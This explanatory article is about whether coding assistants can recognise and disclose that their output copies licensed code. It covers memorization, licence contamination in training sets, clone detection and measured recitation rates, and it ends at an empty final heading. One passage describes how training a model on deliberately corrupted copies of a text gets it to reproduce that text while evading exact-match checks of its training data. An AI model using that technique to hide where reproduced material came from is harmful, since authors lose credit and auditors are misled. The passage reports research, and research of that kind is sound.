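# Whether coding assistants can know and disclose that their code is copied

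## How a code model comes to repeat licensed code

A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, is a program that writes, completes or edits source code at a user's request. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, including source code that programmers publish in repositories (project folders with their history, many of them hosted on GitHub). Most of what these models write does not match any existing file at length, but occasionally a model reproduces a stretch of a particular person's code almost word for word. This is called recitation, a term that excludes common idioms and standard lists such as the Greek alphabet.

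The provenance of recited code is the source or sources it came from, with their authors and licences. The assistant usually omits this information, so a programmer who accepts the suggestion may take on obligations to an author without knowing that the author exists. Whether an assistant can know that its code is copied, and tell the user, depends partly on how the copying happens.

### Learning to predict code

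A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, a bracket or part of a variable name. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, software feeds it files, compares its predictions with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the network's numerical weights to make that token a little more probable. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) describes the goal of training as maximizing the likelihood of the corpus. To write code, the program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. When an assistant fills a gap in the middle of a file, the model takes the code on both sides into account but still generates the missing part token by token, as *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) explains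 for code completion in the language Pharo.

Later training stages change what the model tends to write without changing this procedure. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two such stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples of requests and answers, and reinforcement learning uses a reward signal to favour better output. Both adjust the same weights. Training produces a set of weights, with no library of files for the model to look things up in. Popescu (2025) notes in *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* that some developers include a file's name and path in the training text. A model can therefore learn to associate a piece of code with a path, but this association can fail like any other learned pattern.

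Ordinary next-token prediction is enough to cause recitation. If nearly every training file that begins a certain way also continues the same way, the most probable next token is the one in those files, and so is the token after it. Researchers say a model has memorized particular training examples when it retains them well enough to reproduce them. In an extreme case from 2021, Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, found that an early version of Copilot had offered to start an empty file with the text of the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. The empty file also contributed, because it gave the model nothing specific to continue from and so made common text the likely output.

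### Why duplicated code comes back

Kandpal and colleagues measured how repetition in the training data affected models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, small by present standards, trained on English web text. They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training corpus, generated a large amount of text, and counted how often each sequence reappeared. Sequences that occurred ten times in the corpus reappeared about a thousand times as often as sequences that occurred once, rather than the ten times as often expected if models reproduced text in proportion to its frequency. In a separate comparison, a model trained on a corpus filtered to remove repeated passages emitted about a twentieth as much training text as one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

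Counts of this kind cannot fully separate repetition from simplicity, since a boilerplate notice is both frequent and easy to predict. To address this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted chosen passages into training corpora at random, between zero and 256 times each, and trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on the result. Models memorized a passage more strongly when it appeared more often, but less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. They could also forget a passage that stopped appearing as training went on. The passages were English text, but if the result carries over to code, enlarging the corpus reduces memorization of a function that appears only once, and has much less effect on code whose copies increase along with the corpus.

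The evidence for code is similar. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models on recent Python files, prompted them with the first 50 tokens of 3,000 snippets, and checked whether they reproduced the next 50. The models were more likely to reproduce frequent snippets, with odds ratios of 3.17 in the analysis by broad type of snippet and 8.91 in the analysis by type of code. They also reproduced simple, easily compressed snippets more often, and licence texts far more often than anything else.

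Programmers routinely clone each other's repositories, and *The Stack* (2022), the paper behind one of the main open training sets for code, describes duplication as a bigger problem in code than in other text. Popescu cites a count by Lopes and colleagues, who found that only 85 million of 428 million GitHub files in four languages were unique. In JavaScript, the unique share was 6%. Removing duplicates from the raw data for CodeParrot, a Python training set, cut it by nearly 70%.

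Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorization but does not eliminate it. Exact deduplication removes identical files, while near-deduplication groups files whose text overlaps heavily and keeps one from each group. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated text memorize less, but passages with 408 or more copies in the original corpus remained much easier to extract, probably because the filter had missed some variants. Newer training sets reintroduce copies by including every version of every file in a repository, to teach models how code changes. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured 306 public repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Exact deduplication removes none of them, because no two versions are identical, and near-deduplication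 leaves about two. Chopra did not test how training on these copies affects a model.

### What the licences ask

Copyright covers source code whether or not the author mentions it. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) points out that code published without a licence stays "all rights reserved", even if anyone can read it. The makers of the Pharo training set left out every repository without a licence file for this reason. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) found no formal licence in 83% of the public projects it covered. Earlier studies gave lower figures, partly because they looked at mature projects.

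A licence is the author's permission to use the code, with conditions. Open-source licences are broadly either permissive or copyleft. Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache, allow nearly any reuse, including in closed commercial products, usually on condition that notices and attribution stay with the code. Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, require distributed derivative code to carry the same licence.

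Suppose a developer ships a product containing a forty-line function copied from someone else. If the function is under the MIT licence, the developer may sell the product and keep its source secret, but must include the original copyright notice and the licence text. If the function is under the GPL and the product counts as a derivative of it, the developer must license the product under the GPL, which means sharing its source. Popescu divides licences with this kind of sharing requirement, known as copyleft, into three types. Weak copyleft licences such as the LGPL cover only changes to the original code, strong ones such as the GPL cover the whole derived work, and network ones such as the AGPL also cover software that people use over a network without receiving a copy.

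Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache and BSD require people who redistribute the work to keep its licence text and copyright notice, but much of the AI industry seems to treat these licences as free of conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited data sets and models that their publishers had labelled with these licences, along with the applications built on them. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the data sets and 95.8% of the models. Even when a model came with a proper notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence and revert to default copyright. The audit covers whole data sets and models, not snippets in an assistant's output, but the same condition applies to both. The MIT licence would permit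 a user to reuse a function that an assistant recites, but a user who receives the function without its notice cannot meet the licence's terms, because the user does not know whose name to keep.

### Why permissive training data does not settle the matter

Some developers have tried to avoid the copyleft problem by training only on permissive code. Popescu catalogued 53 models trained on whole code files and found that 23 were said to be trained this way. Permissive code still requires notices. It is also hard to ensure that all the training code is permissive, because a data set's builders normally take the licence from the repository, and the files inside may have come from somewhere else.

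In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Popescu measured how much copyleft code still ends up in training data. Popescu downloaded about 35 million files, in 32 programming languages, from GitHub repositories under the GPL or AGPL and computed a hash of each one, a short code that is in practice the same only for identical files. Popescu then compared these hashes with those of 514 million files in six public training sets and found 38 million exact matches. The last column of the table gives a second measurement, the share of files whose opening comment mentions one of these copyleft licences.

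| Training set | Described as permissive only | Files | Exact copies of strong copyleft files | Copyleft licence in opening comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | Yes | 262.7 million | 16.1 million (6.14%) | 0.78% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 28.8 million | 1.6 million (5.49%) | 0.05% |
| The Pile | No | 18.0 million | 4.1 million (22.80%) | 4.56% |
| CodeParrot | No | 18.7 million | 2.7 million (14.34%) | 15.21% |
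| GitHub-Code | No | 115.1 million | 5.5 million (4.81%) | 6.56% |
| CodeClippy | No | 71.1 million | 8.0 million (11.24%) | 3.97% |

Licence filtering has some effect, since the two filtered sets contain far fewer files with a copyleft notice at the top. But both do slightly worse on exact copies than GitHub-Code, which applied no licence filter. The two columns together suggest that filtering misses copied files that have no notice in the opening comment. In The Stack, files with a copyleft notice there amount to about an eighth of the exact matches, so most of the matching files probably have none. When such a file is in a repository labelled MIT, nothing in its opening lines shows that the label may be wrong.

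The 38 million figure counts hash matches, which show that the same file exists in two places but not which came first. It is therefore not a count of infringements, since a GPL project may properly have taken the file from a permissive one. It also undercounts shared files, because Popescu downloaded at most 10,000 repositories per language and counted only identical files. A follow-up on Java code in The Stack v2, the successor to The Stack, found about 900,000 exact matches with copyleft files and another 800,000 near-duplicates.

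To study which way code had been copied, Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code, an archive of nearly all public version histories, to find the project in which each file in The Stack v2 first appeared. Of 583 million files, 90 million occurred in more than one project, and for two thirds of those the data set named a different project from the one with the earliest copy. About 1.02 million files with a permissive label traced back to projects under restrictive licences, as did 1.87 million that the data set listed as having no licence. Another 10.3 million files labelled permissive came from projects with no licence. The restrictive cases total nearly three million files, or about half a percent of the data set, far below Popescu's 6% for the original Stack. The two data sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the suspicion that many of Popescu's matches are innocent. This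 method can also misjudge a file's origin or licence, because the earliest public copy may not be the true original and a single file can carry a different licence from the project around it.

Better licence detection would catch some of this. The Stack v2 had no repository-level licence information for about 97% of repositories and relied on detection software. Popescu suggests that such software can mistake an unusual licence for none. Many authors also state their wishes outside any standard licence. In most of the six datasets, between 5% and 7.5% of opening comments contained some ownership claim or limit on sharing, and one file in RedPajama was marked proprietary and confidential. But detection depends on what a file contains, and copying often removes the record of where the code came from. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026), which maps direct copying between open-source projects,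 notes that such copying leaves no trace in the package managers that normally record what a program depends on.

### What "knowing" could mean

Ziegler ended the 2021 Copilot study by noting that people recite too. He could still recite poems from school, but he wrote, "I know when I'm quoting." He wanted to know when Copilot was quoting as well, so that he could look up the code's background and give credit where it was due.

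"Know" can mean three things here. One is that the network contains a signal, some measurable quantity in the model's internal activity or its probabilities that differs between recited and newly composed code. Such a signal could exist without ever affecting the output. Kandpal and colleagues tested simple versions of it by comparing the model's perplexity on a passage, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, with an independent estimate of how easy the passage is to predict, such as its length after compression. Text that is much more predictable to the model than this estimate suggests is probably memorized. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best scores reached 0.90 for passages with many copies in the training data, but were close to 0.5 for passages that occurred once. So in these small models, the signal was clearest for the text they were most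 likely to reproduce and nearly absent for rare text, such as a function with a single author.

Disclosure may also mean self-report, in which the assistant writes that a function comes from a certain project under a certain licence. The model generates that statement token by token, just as it generates the function, and it doesn't check any record unless the product gives it a search tool. The statement can be true, invented, or itself memorized from the training data. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023) cites an early case in which Copilot produced a well-known routine for the fast inverse square root and attached the wrong author and the wrong licence. Such false notices are not surprising, because models readily memorize licence texts and a popular licence header is a likely way to begin a file, whoever wrote the rest.

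Ziegler proposed that the product around the model search for overlap with the training data, as he had done in the study, and that the interface show where the code was quoted from. This check works even if the network holds no usable signal and the model would answer every question about its sources wrongly. However, it covers only the code in its index and catches only the kinds of similarity that its matching rule allows for. It also returns only a place where the code can be found. If the code has been copied widely, that place may be neither the original project nor one that kept the author's licence.

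## Telling copying from independent creation

A match between an assistant's output and public code shows only that the two are similar. Two programmers who solve the same small problem may write nearly the same lines, and so may a model that has learned the usual solution. If an assistant reported every similarity, most of its notices would be false alarms. Useful disclosure therefore requires knowing which similarities are strong enough to show copying.

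### Four types of code clone

Software researchers call similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types, which Roy and Cordy (2007) define in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*. Take an invented function that adds up library fines at 25 cents a day:

```python
def total_fines(loans, today):
    total = 0
    for loan in loans:
        days = today - loan.due
        if days > 0:
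            total += days * 25  # cents per day
    return total
```

A Type 1 clone is identical apart from layout and comments:

```python
def total_fines(loans, today):
    # add up everything owed
    total = 0
    for loan in loans:
        days = today - loan.due
        if days > 0: total += days * 25
    return total
```

A Type 2 clone may also change names, literal values and data types, but keeps the same statements in the same order:

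```python
def parking_charges(cars, now):
    amount = 0
    for car in cars:
        hours = now - car.paid_until
        if hours > 0:
            amount += hours * 40
    return amount
```

In a Type 3 clone, someone has also added, removed or changed statements:

```python
def parking_charges(cars, now):
    amount = 0
    for car in cars:
        if car.has_permit:
            continue
        hours = now - car.paid_until
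        if hours > 0:
            amount += hours * 40
    return min(amount, 5000)
```

A Type 4 clone of the original does the same job in different code:

```python
def total_fines(loans, today):
    return 25 * sum(max(0, today - loan.due) for loan in loans)
```

Clones of Types 1 to 3 often come from copying and pasting, but code can be a clone without having been copied. Two people who have never seen each other's work can produce a Type 4 pair. Roy and Cordy also describe "accidental cloning", in which programmers write similar code because they are using the same library for a similar purpose. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a clone. Some set the minimum length at six lines and others at fifty, and in one experiment three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones that software had flagged.

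A Type 1 match is evidence of copying because programmers working separately seldom write the same text, at least for whole programs. Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016), in *How Are Functionally Similar Code Clones Syntactically Different?*, ran clone detectors on 2,800 Java and C solutions to problems from a Google programming contest. No two complete files for the same problem were alike in syntax, and fewer than 16% of pairs were alike even in part. An earlier study they cite found that such tools detected at most 1% of independently written code with the same behaviour. A short function leaves much less room for variation than a contest program, so a match on six lines is weaker evidence of copying than these figures suggest.

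### Similarity, membership, memorization and copying

Similarity, membership, memorization and copying are four different facts about generated code. Similarity means that two texts resemble each other. Membership means that a given piece of code was in the model's training data, and memorization means that the model can reproduce it. Copying means that the output reads as it does because the source reads as it does. None of these facts implies the next, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

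A model's code can resemble a file that was not in its training data. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a programmer has typed `range(10` and the model adds the closing parenthesis. The result matches a line in many files, including files the model was not trained on.

The presence of code in the training data does not mean the model memorized it either, and most training code is never reproduced. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo-3-32B the openings of Python functions from one of its training sets. The model completed only 1.6% of the functions nearly word for word.

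Even memorization does not show that a particular output is a copy. For example, a model that can reproduce the library-fines function from its first two lines may write something quite different when asked in plain English for a function that adds up fines.

Copying can also happen without memorization. A coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them and runs tests in a loop, can copy from a file in the user's project that was never in its training data. *code_transformed* (2025) compared solutions written by models and by people for the same algorithm problems. The model's code resembled the human solution most when its input included that solution, and least when its input contained only the problem description. An assistant may therefore be able to identify the source of a passage copied from its context, even if it cannot trace what it learned in training.

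### Comparing with a model that never saw the code

To separate memorization from skill, one can ask what the model would have written without the example. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns this into a definition. For a training example *x* and some measure of how well a model performs on it:

mem(*x*) = average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*

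A large difference between the two averages means the model does well on *x* because it saw *x*. If both averages are high, *x* is easy to predict.

Pappu and colleagues adapt the definition to code completion. They split *x* into a prompt and a target, the text that should follow. The target model is trained on the full data set, and the reference model, which they call the control, is trained on the same data without *x*. Both models continue the prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. The example counts as memorized if the target model's output is within a distance *k* of the target and the reference model's output is not. The distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. They set *k* at 0.1, which allows about 30 edits in a passage of 300 characters. Under this definition `range(10` is not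 memorized, because both models close the parenthesis.

A true reference model is rarely available, because the definition requires a new training run for every example. Training many models on random subsets of the data requires fewer runs, since each model can serve as the reference for every example it missed. Even so, the original experiments used 400 trained models, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) retrained a model for each passage they checked, which took 50 models for 50 passages, even though the model had only 124 million parameters. Companies are unlikely to retrain a commercial model to find out where one function came from, and outsiders cannot do so because they do not have the training data.

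Researchers therefore use substitutes. Pappu and colleagues trained one fixed reference model without any of the examples under test. They also discarded targets shorter than ten tokens and examples whose prompt already resembled the answer. Meeus and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before the training stage they were studying. OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% of the Python functions nearly word for word, but the earlier checkpoint already reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions met the counterfactual test, about a third of the share found by raw matching.

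That 0.5% could be too high or too low. The later model was also trained on much other data, so some of the difference may come from better programming skill. The earlier checkpoint may also have been trained on near-identical code, in which case the comparison would miss some memorization.

Tiwari and colleagues test for memorization without reference models. To pass, the model must give a continuation *s* a high probability after its prompt *p*, and this probability must be much higher than the average probability of *s* after prompts drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also likely after many other openings, so it fails the second condition. In English text from the training data of two older model families, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have classified as memorized also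 failed the second condition. On the 50 passages with true reference models, the new score correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71.

This test can be too lenient for judging provenance because it detects a link between a continuation and one particular prompt. A copyright notice that appears in thousands of projects follows many different openings, so the test may classify it as just common text even though the model learned its exact wording from those files.

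Another substitute is to alter the prompt. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes of increasing strength to the prompts of 19 benchmarks and scored each model by its largest sudden drop in performance. They expected a model that had memorized an answer to fail abruptly, and one that understood the problem to decline gradually. StarCoder, an open code model, had some of its highest scores on APPS, a set of programming problems that the paper lists among StarCoder's training data. But they acknowledge that a model may also fail abruptly because it never understood the problem well, so a high score can be a reason to suspect memorization but doesn't prove it.

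### A standard for striking similarity

Without a reference model, an investigator has only the two pieces of code. In a similar situation in copyright law, where nobody can prove that the second author had access to the first work, a court may infer copying if the similarity is so striking that it rules out independent creation. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how similar generated code must be to rule it out.

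The researchers chose WizardCoder, a model with 15 billion parameters, because its training data is public. From that data they drew 10,000 Python functions at random, each with a description and a body of more than six lines. They took another 10,000 from repositories under restrictive licences, which the makers of the training data had tried to leave out. To make sure the model had not seen these, they discarded any function that resembled one in the training data, using a low similarity threshold of 0.2, where 1 means identical. They then gave WizardCoder each function up to the body, including the imports, the description and any comments at the top of the file, and had it write the rest.

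The model generally came closer to the original for functions it had seen. Yet some outputs for unseen functions were also very similar, and a few reached a similarity of 1. Xu and colleagues concluded that text similarity cannot settle the matter alone, and looked for features that would make a chance match less likely. Their standard has four conditions:

- The body of the original function has more than 10 lines.
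- Its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points plus one, is above 3.
- Text similarity, the highest of three common measures, is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

They then repeated the test on new samples built the same way and added Poro, a general-purpose model trained on the same code.

| Sample | Model | Hits among 10,000 functions seen in training | Hits among 10,000 unseen functions |
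|---|---|---|---|
| First | WizardCoder | 24 | 0 |
| Validation | WizardCoder | 31 | 0 |
| Validation | Poro | 2 | 0 |

Five experienced developers and three software lawyers then examined the 33 validation hits without knowing where the code came from. On average, the reviewers ruled out independent creation in 32 of them. They pointed to identical variable names, similar structure, and comments with the same wording in the same places. One wrote that such a match in names is "hard to come by in standalone creations".

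In one match shown in the paper, WizardCoder reproduced most of a 26-line function, including six comments, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The function is called `winner` and belongs to a game, but its description reads "Shows basic usage of the Sheets API", so the game's developer had probably pasted in a tutorial sample. The standard correctly detects copying here but cannot establish where the code was first written, which was probably not the matching file.

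### How far the standard can be trusted

The absence of false alarms is only partly reassuring, because Xu and colleagues built the unseen group by removing every function that resembled training code. This also removed the functions that many people write in much the same way, for which a model is most likely to match someone else's code by chance. The validation samples went through the same filter, so testing on them cannot reveal the problem. A harder test would use functions that are new to the model but solve common problems.

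Some hits could also be false alarms. Zero false alarms in 10,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, by the usual 95% bound. In validation, the standard caught 0.31% of the functions that WizardCoder had seen. If only one in ten of the functions that an assistant writes had a counterpart in its training data, nearly half of the hits could be false alarms in the worst case. Chance matches are also more likely in practice than in this experiment, because a search tool compares each output with millions of functions, while Xu and colleagues compared it with a single known one.

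The reviewers' verdict only partly supports the standard. All 33 pairs they judged were hits, and all came from training data, so the verdict cannot show how often they would wrongly rule out independent creation.

The standard's recall, the share of real copies it catches, is unknown, and Xu and colleagues accept that it may be poor. In one of their examples, WizardCoder matched a 27-line function with a similarity of 0.88, but the match falls short of the standard because it has no matching comments and too few decision points. The library-fines function above has a body of six lines and a complexity of 3, so even a perfect copy of it would not count. Deleting the comments from a copied function is also enough to escape the standard. It therefore works best as a conservative test, since a hit is good evidence of copying but a miss is only weak evidence against it. Xu and colleagues went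 on to use it to test whether 14 models could name the licence of code they had reproduced.

### Why a low score does not show independence

Low similarity scores have nevertheless been used as evidence in licence disputes. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects character encodings, released a version rewritten with a coding agent and moved it from the copyleft LGPL to the permissive MIT licence. The original author objected that people who had been exposed to the old code could not escape its licence by rewriting it. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found at most 1.29% similarity between the two versions. JPlag ignores names and layout and measures how much of two programs consists of matching runs of syntax, so it is good at finding Type 1 and Type 2 clones but is not designed to find Type 4.

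Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects from the ground up, with the original code in the workspace throughout. Of 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity on JPlag and six scored below 5%. Most of the low-scoring rewrites still passed tests comparing their behaviour with the original's, although the tests ran only part of each program. A rewrite can therefore score low even when the agent had full access to the source. Scores also varied between runs. Three agents each rewrote every project three times under identical instructions, and in 7 of the 18 agent-project pairs the three scores fell on both sides of 25%.

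Moumoula and colleagues also looked for traces that might survive a rewrite. The rewrites kept 54% of the originals' outside libraries and 48% of a set of distinctive details, such as unusual strings and settings. Unrelated projects shared far fewer. The researchers also wrote their own version of each project from a description of what it should do. These versions shared about as many of the details as the rewrites did, and neither the libraries nor the details could distinguish the two groups better than chance. The test was small, with only one independent version per project, but it shows that much of what looks like a trace of the source can come from the task itself. The LiCoEval experiment lacks this comparison because it had no independent solutions to the same problems.

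### Exact matches without the source in training

A language model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contains no exact copy of it, although people often take a long exact match as proof that the text was there. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on English web pages and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch on what remained. The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

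The models had not invented this text independently. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen passages and found near-copies of every one. Some of the passages were template text, such as a genealogy site's questions about where a family came from, in which little but the surname changes between pages. In code, such pages would be Type 2 clones. The researchers deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, which removed about 31% of the training data. Models trained on the remaining text completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had produced a complex passage without related text to learn from.

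They also showed that someone could exploit this. They took texts too recent to have been in the models' training data and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing about half of the tokens with random ones. No copy contained a long run of the original, so a check for matching sequences in the training data would have found nothing. Yet after brief training on such copies, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete one of the texts word for word.

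The experiments used web text rather than code, and 50 tokens are only a few lines of a program. If anything, the effect should be stronger for code, because public repositories contain many altered copies of the same files. The effect also exposes a weakness in counterfactual memorization as a test of copying. If a hundred projects contain slightly different versions of one author's function, a reference model trained without one version still reproduces the function. The test then shows no memorization of that version, although the wording comes from the author's code. The test is useful only if all the near-copies are removed together.

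An exact match on a long, unusual piece of code is strong evidence that the model learned from some version of it, but weak evidence about which one. A company may truthfully say that a repository was never in its training data even though its model reproduces a function from that repository, because the model learned the function from someone else's copy.

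## How often models repeat existing code

Published rates of copying range from one suggestion in 11,000 to more than four outputs in ten. Models differ, but much of the gap comes from what researchers count as copying and how they prompt them.

### GitHub's count from 2021

The oldest of these figures comes from Ziegler's 2021 study for GitHub and describes a model long out of use. Nearly 300 employees used an early Copilot in their daily work, and Ziegler collected the 453,780 suggestions it made for Python code. The suggestions covered 396 user weeks, each a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python.

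A filter looked for sequences of at least 60 "words" that also occurred in Copilot's training code. Each bracket or punctuation mark counted as a word and layout did not count, so 60 words are about six lines. Code the user had already typed also counted if the match extended back into it. Only 473 suggestions passed the filter, about one in a thousand. Ziegler then sorted these by hand, with help from other developers. Removing near-repeats of the same suggestion left 185. Of these, 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard lists or the usual way of doing a common task, and the other 41 were recitations.

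That is one recitation per ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. One developer would rarely notice it, but a company with a hundred such developers would get about ten recitations a week.

In 35 of the 41 cases, the matching code appeared more than a hundred times in the training data, and in every case it appeared in at least ten files. Copilot mostly recited near the start of a file. One suggestion came almost entirely from robotics coursework that was online in several versions.

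Ziegler wanted Copilot to show users these matches, so the filter's false alarms also mattered. The filter would have produced slightly more than one hit per user week. About 17% of the hits would have been recitations, and the rest would have been repetitive or standard code. (The 17% appears to include repeats of the same suggestion, since 41 of the 185 distinct hits were recitations, or 22%.)

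All the users were GitHub and Microsoft developers, some of whom worked on Python only part of the time. After the trial, GitHub stopped Copilot from making suggestions in nearly empty files, which would have prevented some of the recitations. However, the filter needed an unbroken match, so it could miss code that the model had lightly altered.

### Code that behaves the same but reads differently

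Filters of this kind cannot find Type 4 clones, which do the same job as the original in different code. Meeus and colleagues measured how often models write such clones of functions from their training data, a behavior they call functional memorization.

The researchers tested four open models: OLMo-3 with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters, StarCoder with 15 billion, and CrystalCoder with 7 billion. The OLMo-3 tests covered Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, and the other two covered only Python. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the models' training data and had another language model pick out those with meaningful logic, such as pricing rules, that an owner might want to keep confidential. Only 7% to 10% of the functions passed this filter. Most of the test sets had 5,000 functions.

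Each model received the function's first line, which gives its name and parameters, along with the code just before it in the file, up to 250 tokens in all. The researchers left out the description of what the function does. The model then wrote the rest, always choosing the most probable next token.

To compare behaviour, one has to run both the original and the generated function on the same inputs. Most real code does not run by itself, because it depends on other files, databases or web services. A coding agent (Claude Code) therefore built a stand-in environment for each function and chose ten varied inputs. In one Python set, this gave a usable result for 90% of the functions, compared with 12.8% for the best procedure without an agent. The agent recorded everything a caller could observe, including returned values, errors, printed text and changes to files. For a training function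 *x* and a generated function *y*, the similarity is then:

sim(*x*, *y*) = number of inputs on which *x* and *y* give the same observable results ÷ number of inputs tested

A test counted only if the original ran without error on at least eight inputs, gave at least two different results, and executed at least 80% of its lines in the process. The researchers classified a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

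- The target model's version has a similarity of at least 0.8.
- Its text differs from the original, with a BLEU score below 0.75. BLEU measures how many short runs of one to four tokens two texts share.
- The reference model's version has a similarity below 0.8.

The third condition applies the counterfactual test to behaviour. The reference was again an earlier checkpoint or a version of the model trained less on the code in question. This condition matters because the reference can already match some functions' behaviour, as the reference for OLMo-3-32B did for 6.3% of the C functions.

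Across the models and languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three conditions. The models memorized between 0.3% and 1.0% of the selected functions nearly word for word, again judged against the reference. OLMo-3-32B had the highest rates of functional memorization, at 3.4% for C and Rust and 1.7% for Java and Go.

Copying of text and copying of behaviour overlap little. Text comparison missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour OLMo-3-32B reproduced, and 67% of the functions that matched in text behaved differently. In one case, the model wrote a function that fetches book ratings from Goodreads almost exactly as it appeared in the training data, but put a variable where the original had a secret access key. The function failed every behavioural test, so an audit that only runs the code would miss this copy.

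Running the tests took two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster substitute. The best one was asking a language model whether two functions were equivalent. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the non-equivalent pairs, this method identified 68% of the equivalent ones. However, only about 2% of the pairs in that test were equivalent, so roughly four in ten flags would have been wrong.

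The two kinds of copying also have different causes. Functions that the model reproduced nearly word for word had more near-copies in the training data. Functions that it reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 "semantic" duplicates (functions with similar meaning but different text), compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Ordinary deduplication compares text, so it would not remove semantic duplicates.

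Meeus and colleagues tried to train 275 Python functions out of OLMo-3-32B after it had memorized them in either way. Two of their methods could reduce memorization to the level of the earlier checkpoint, but they lowered the model's overall usefulness score to about 75% of what it had been. A method that taught the model to prefer a different, working function lowered the score less.

### A commission table from Bulgaria

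The paper's main example is the function `calculate_commission_rate`, which takes a city and a sales volume. The version in the training data contains a table of rates for three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. The rates change at sales of 500, 1,000 and 10,000, and the function loops through the table until it finds the right band.

OLMo-3-32B received only the function's first line, which mentions no country or rates. It wrote a function with the same three cities, the same thresholds and matching rates, but arranged the table differently and replaced the loop with a chain of conditions. The earlier checkpoint, given the same line, made up flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

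The BLEU score between the original and OLMo-3-32B's version was 0.26, far below the threshold for a near-verbatim copy. The two functions behaved the same on 80% of the inputs. They differed on unknown cities, for example, where the original raises an error and the model's version returns a rate of zero. No programmer would guess these cities and rates from the function's name, so the model must have learned them from the training data.

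It is less clear whose commission table this was. Meeus and colleagues found other functions in the training data that implement much the same table with different code. SoftUni, a Bulgarian programming school, has published a different beginners' exercise about a neighbourhood shop with different prices in Sofia, Plovdiv and Varna, which suggests that the commission table also comes from coursework that many students have solved. The selection step was supposed to remove coursework but may have failed here. If so, the example is still good evidence of functional memorization, but it does not show a leak of any company's business rules. There would also be no single programmer to credit, since the numbers would have come from the exercise and each student would have written a separate solution.

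### Why the rates are so far apart

The rates of functional memorization are 30 to 400 times Ziegler's rate of recitation per suggestion. One reason is that every function in the newer test came from the training data, so there was always an original to reproduce, whereas much of what programmers ask for has no close counterpart in that data. The test also covered only a selected 10% or less of the functions, and the rate for the rest could be higher or lower.

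The prompts also made copying easier. They included the original function's first line and often the code before it. Programmers would rarely type exactly that text unless they were working on a copy of the same project.

A longer output has more places where a six-line match could occur, so a study that counts any long match will find more of them. But a study that requires a whole function to match will find fewer matches in longer output, because the model has to reproduce more code correctly. Ziegler counted individual suggestions, while Meeus and colleagues counted whole functions of at least ten lines.

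Larger models also reproduce more code. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 had functional memorization rates 20% to 70% higher than those of the 7-billion-parameter version, which was trained on the same data. StarCoder and CrystalCoder had the lowest rates, at 0.3% to 0.5%, but this may partly be because they are worse at programming, and a model has to write a working function to reproduce its behaviour. The trend with size suggests that the much larger commercial models retain more code.

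### What models can reproduce and what they do reproduce

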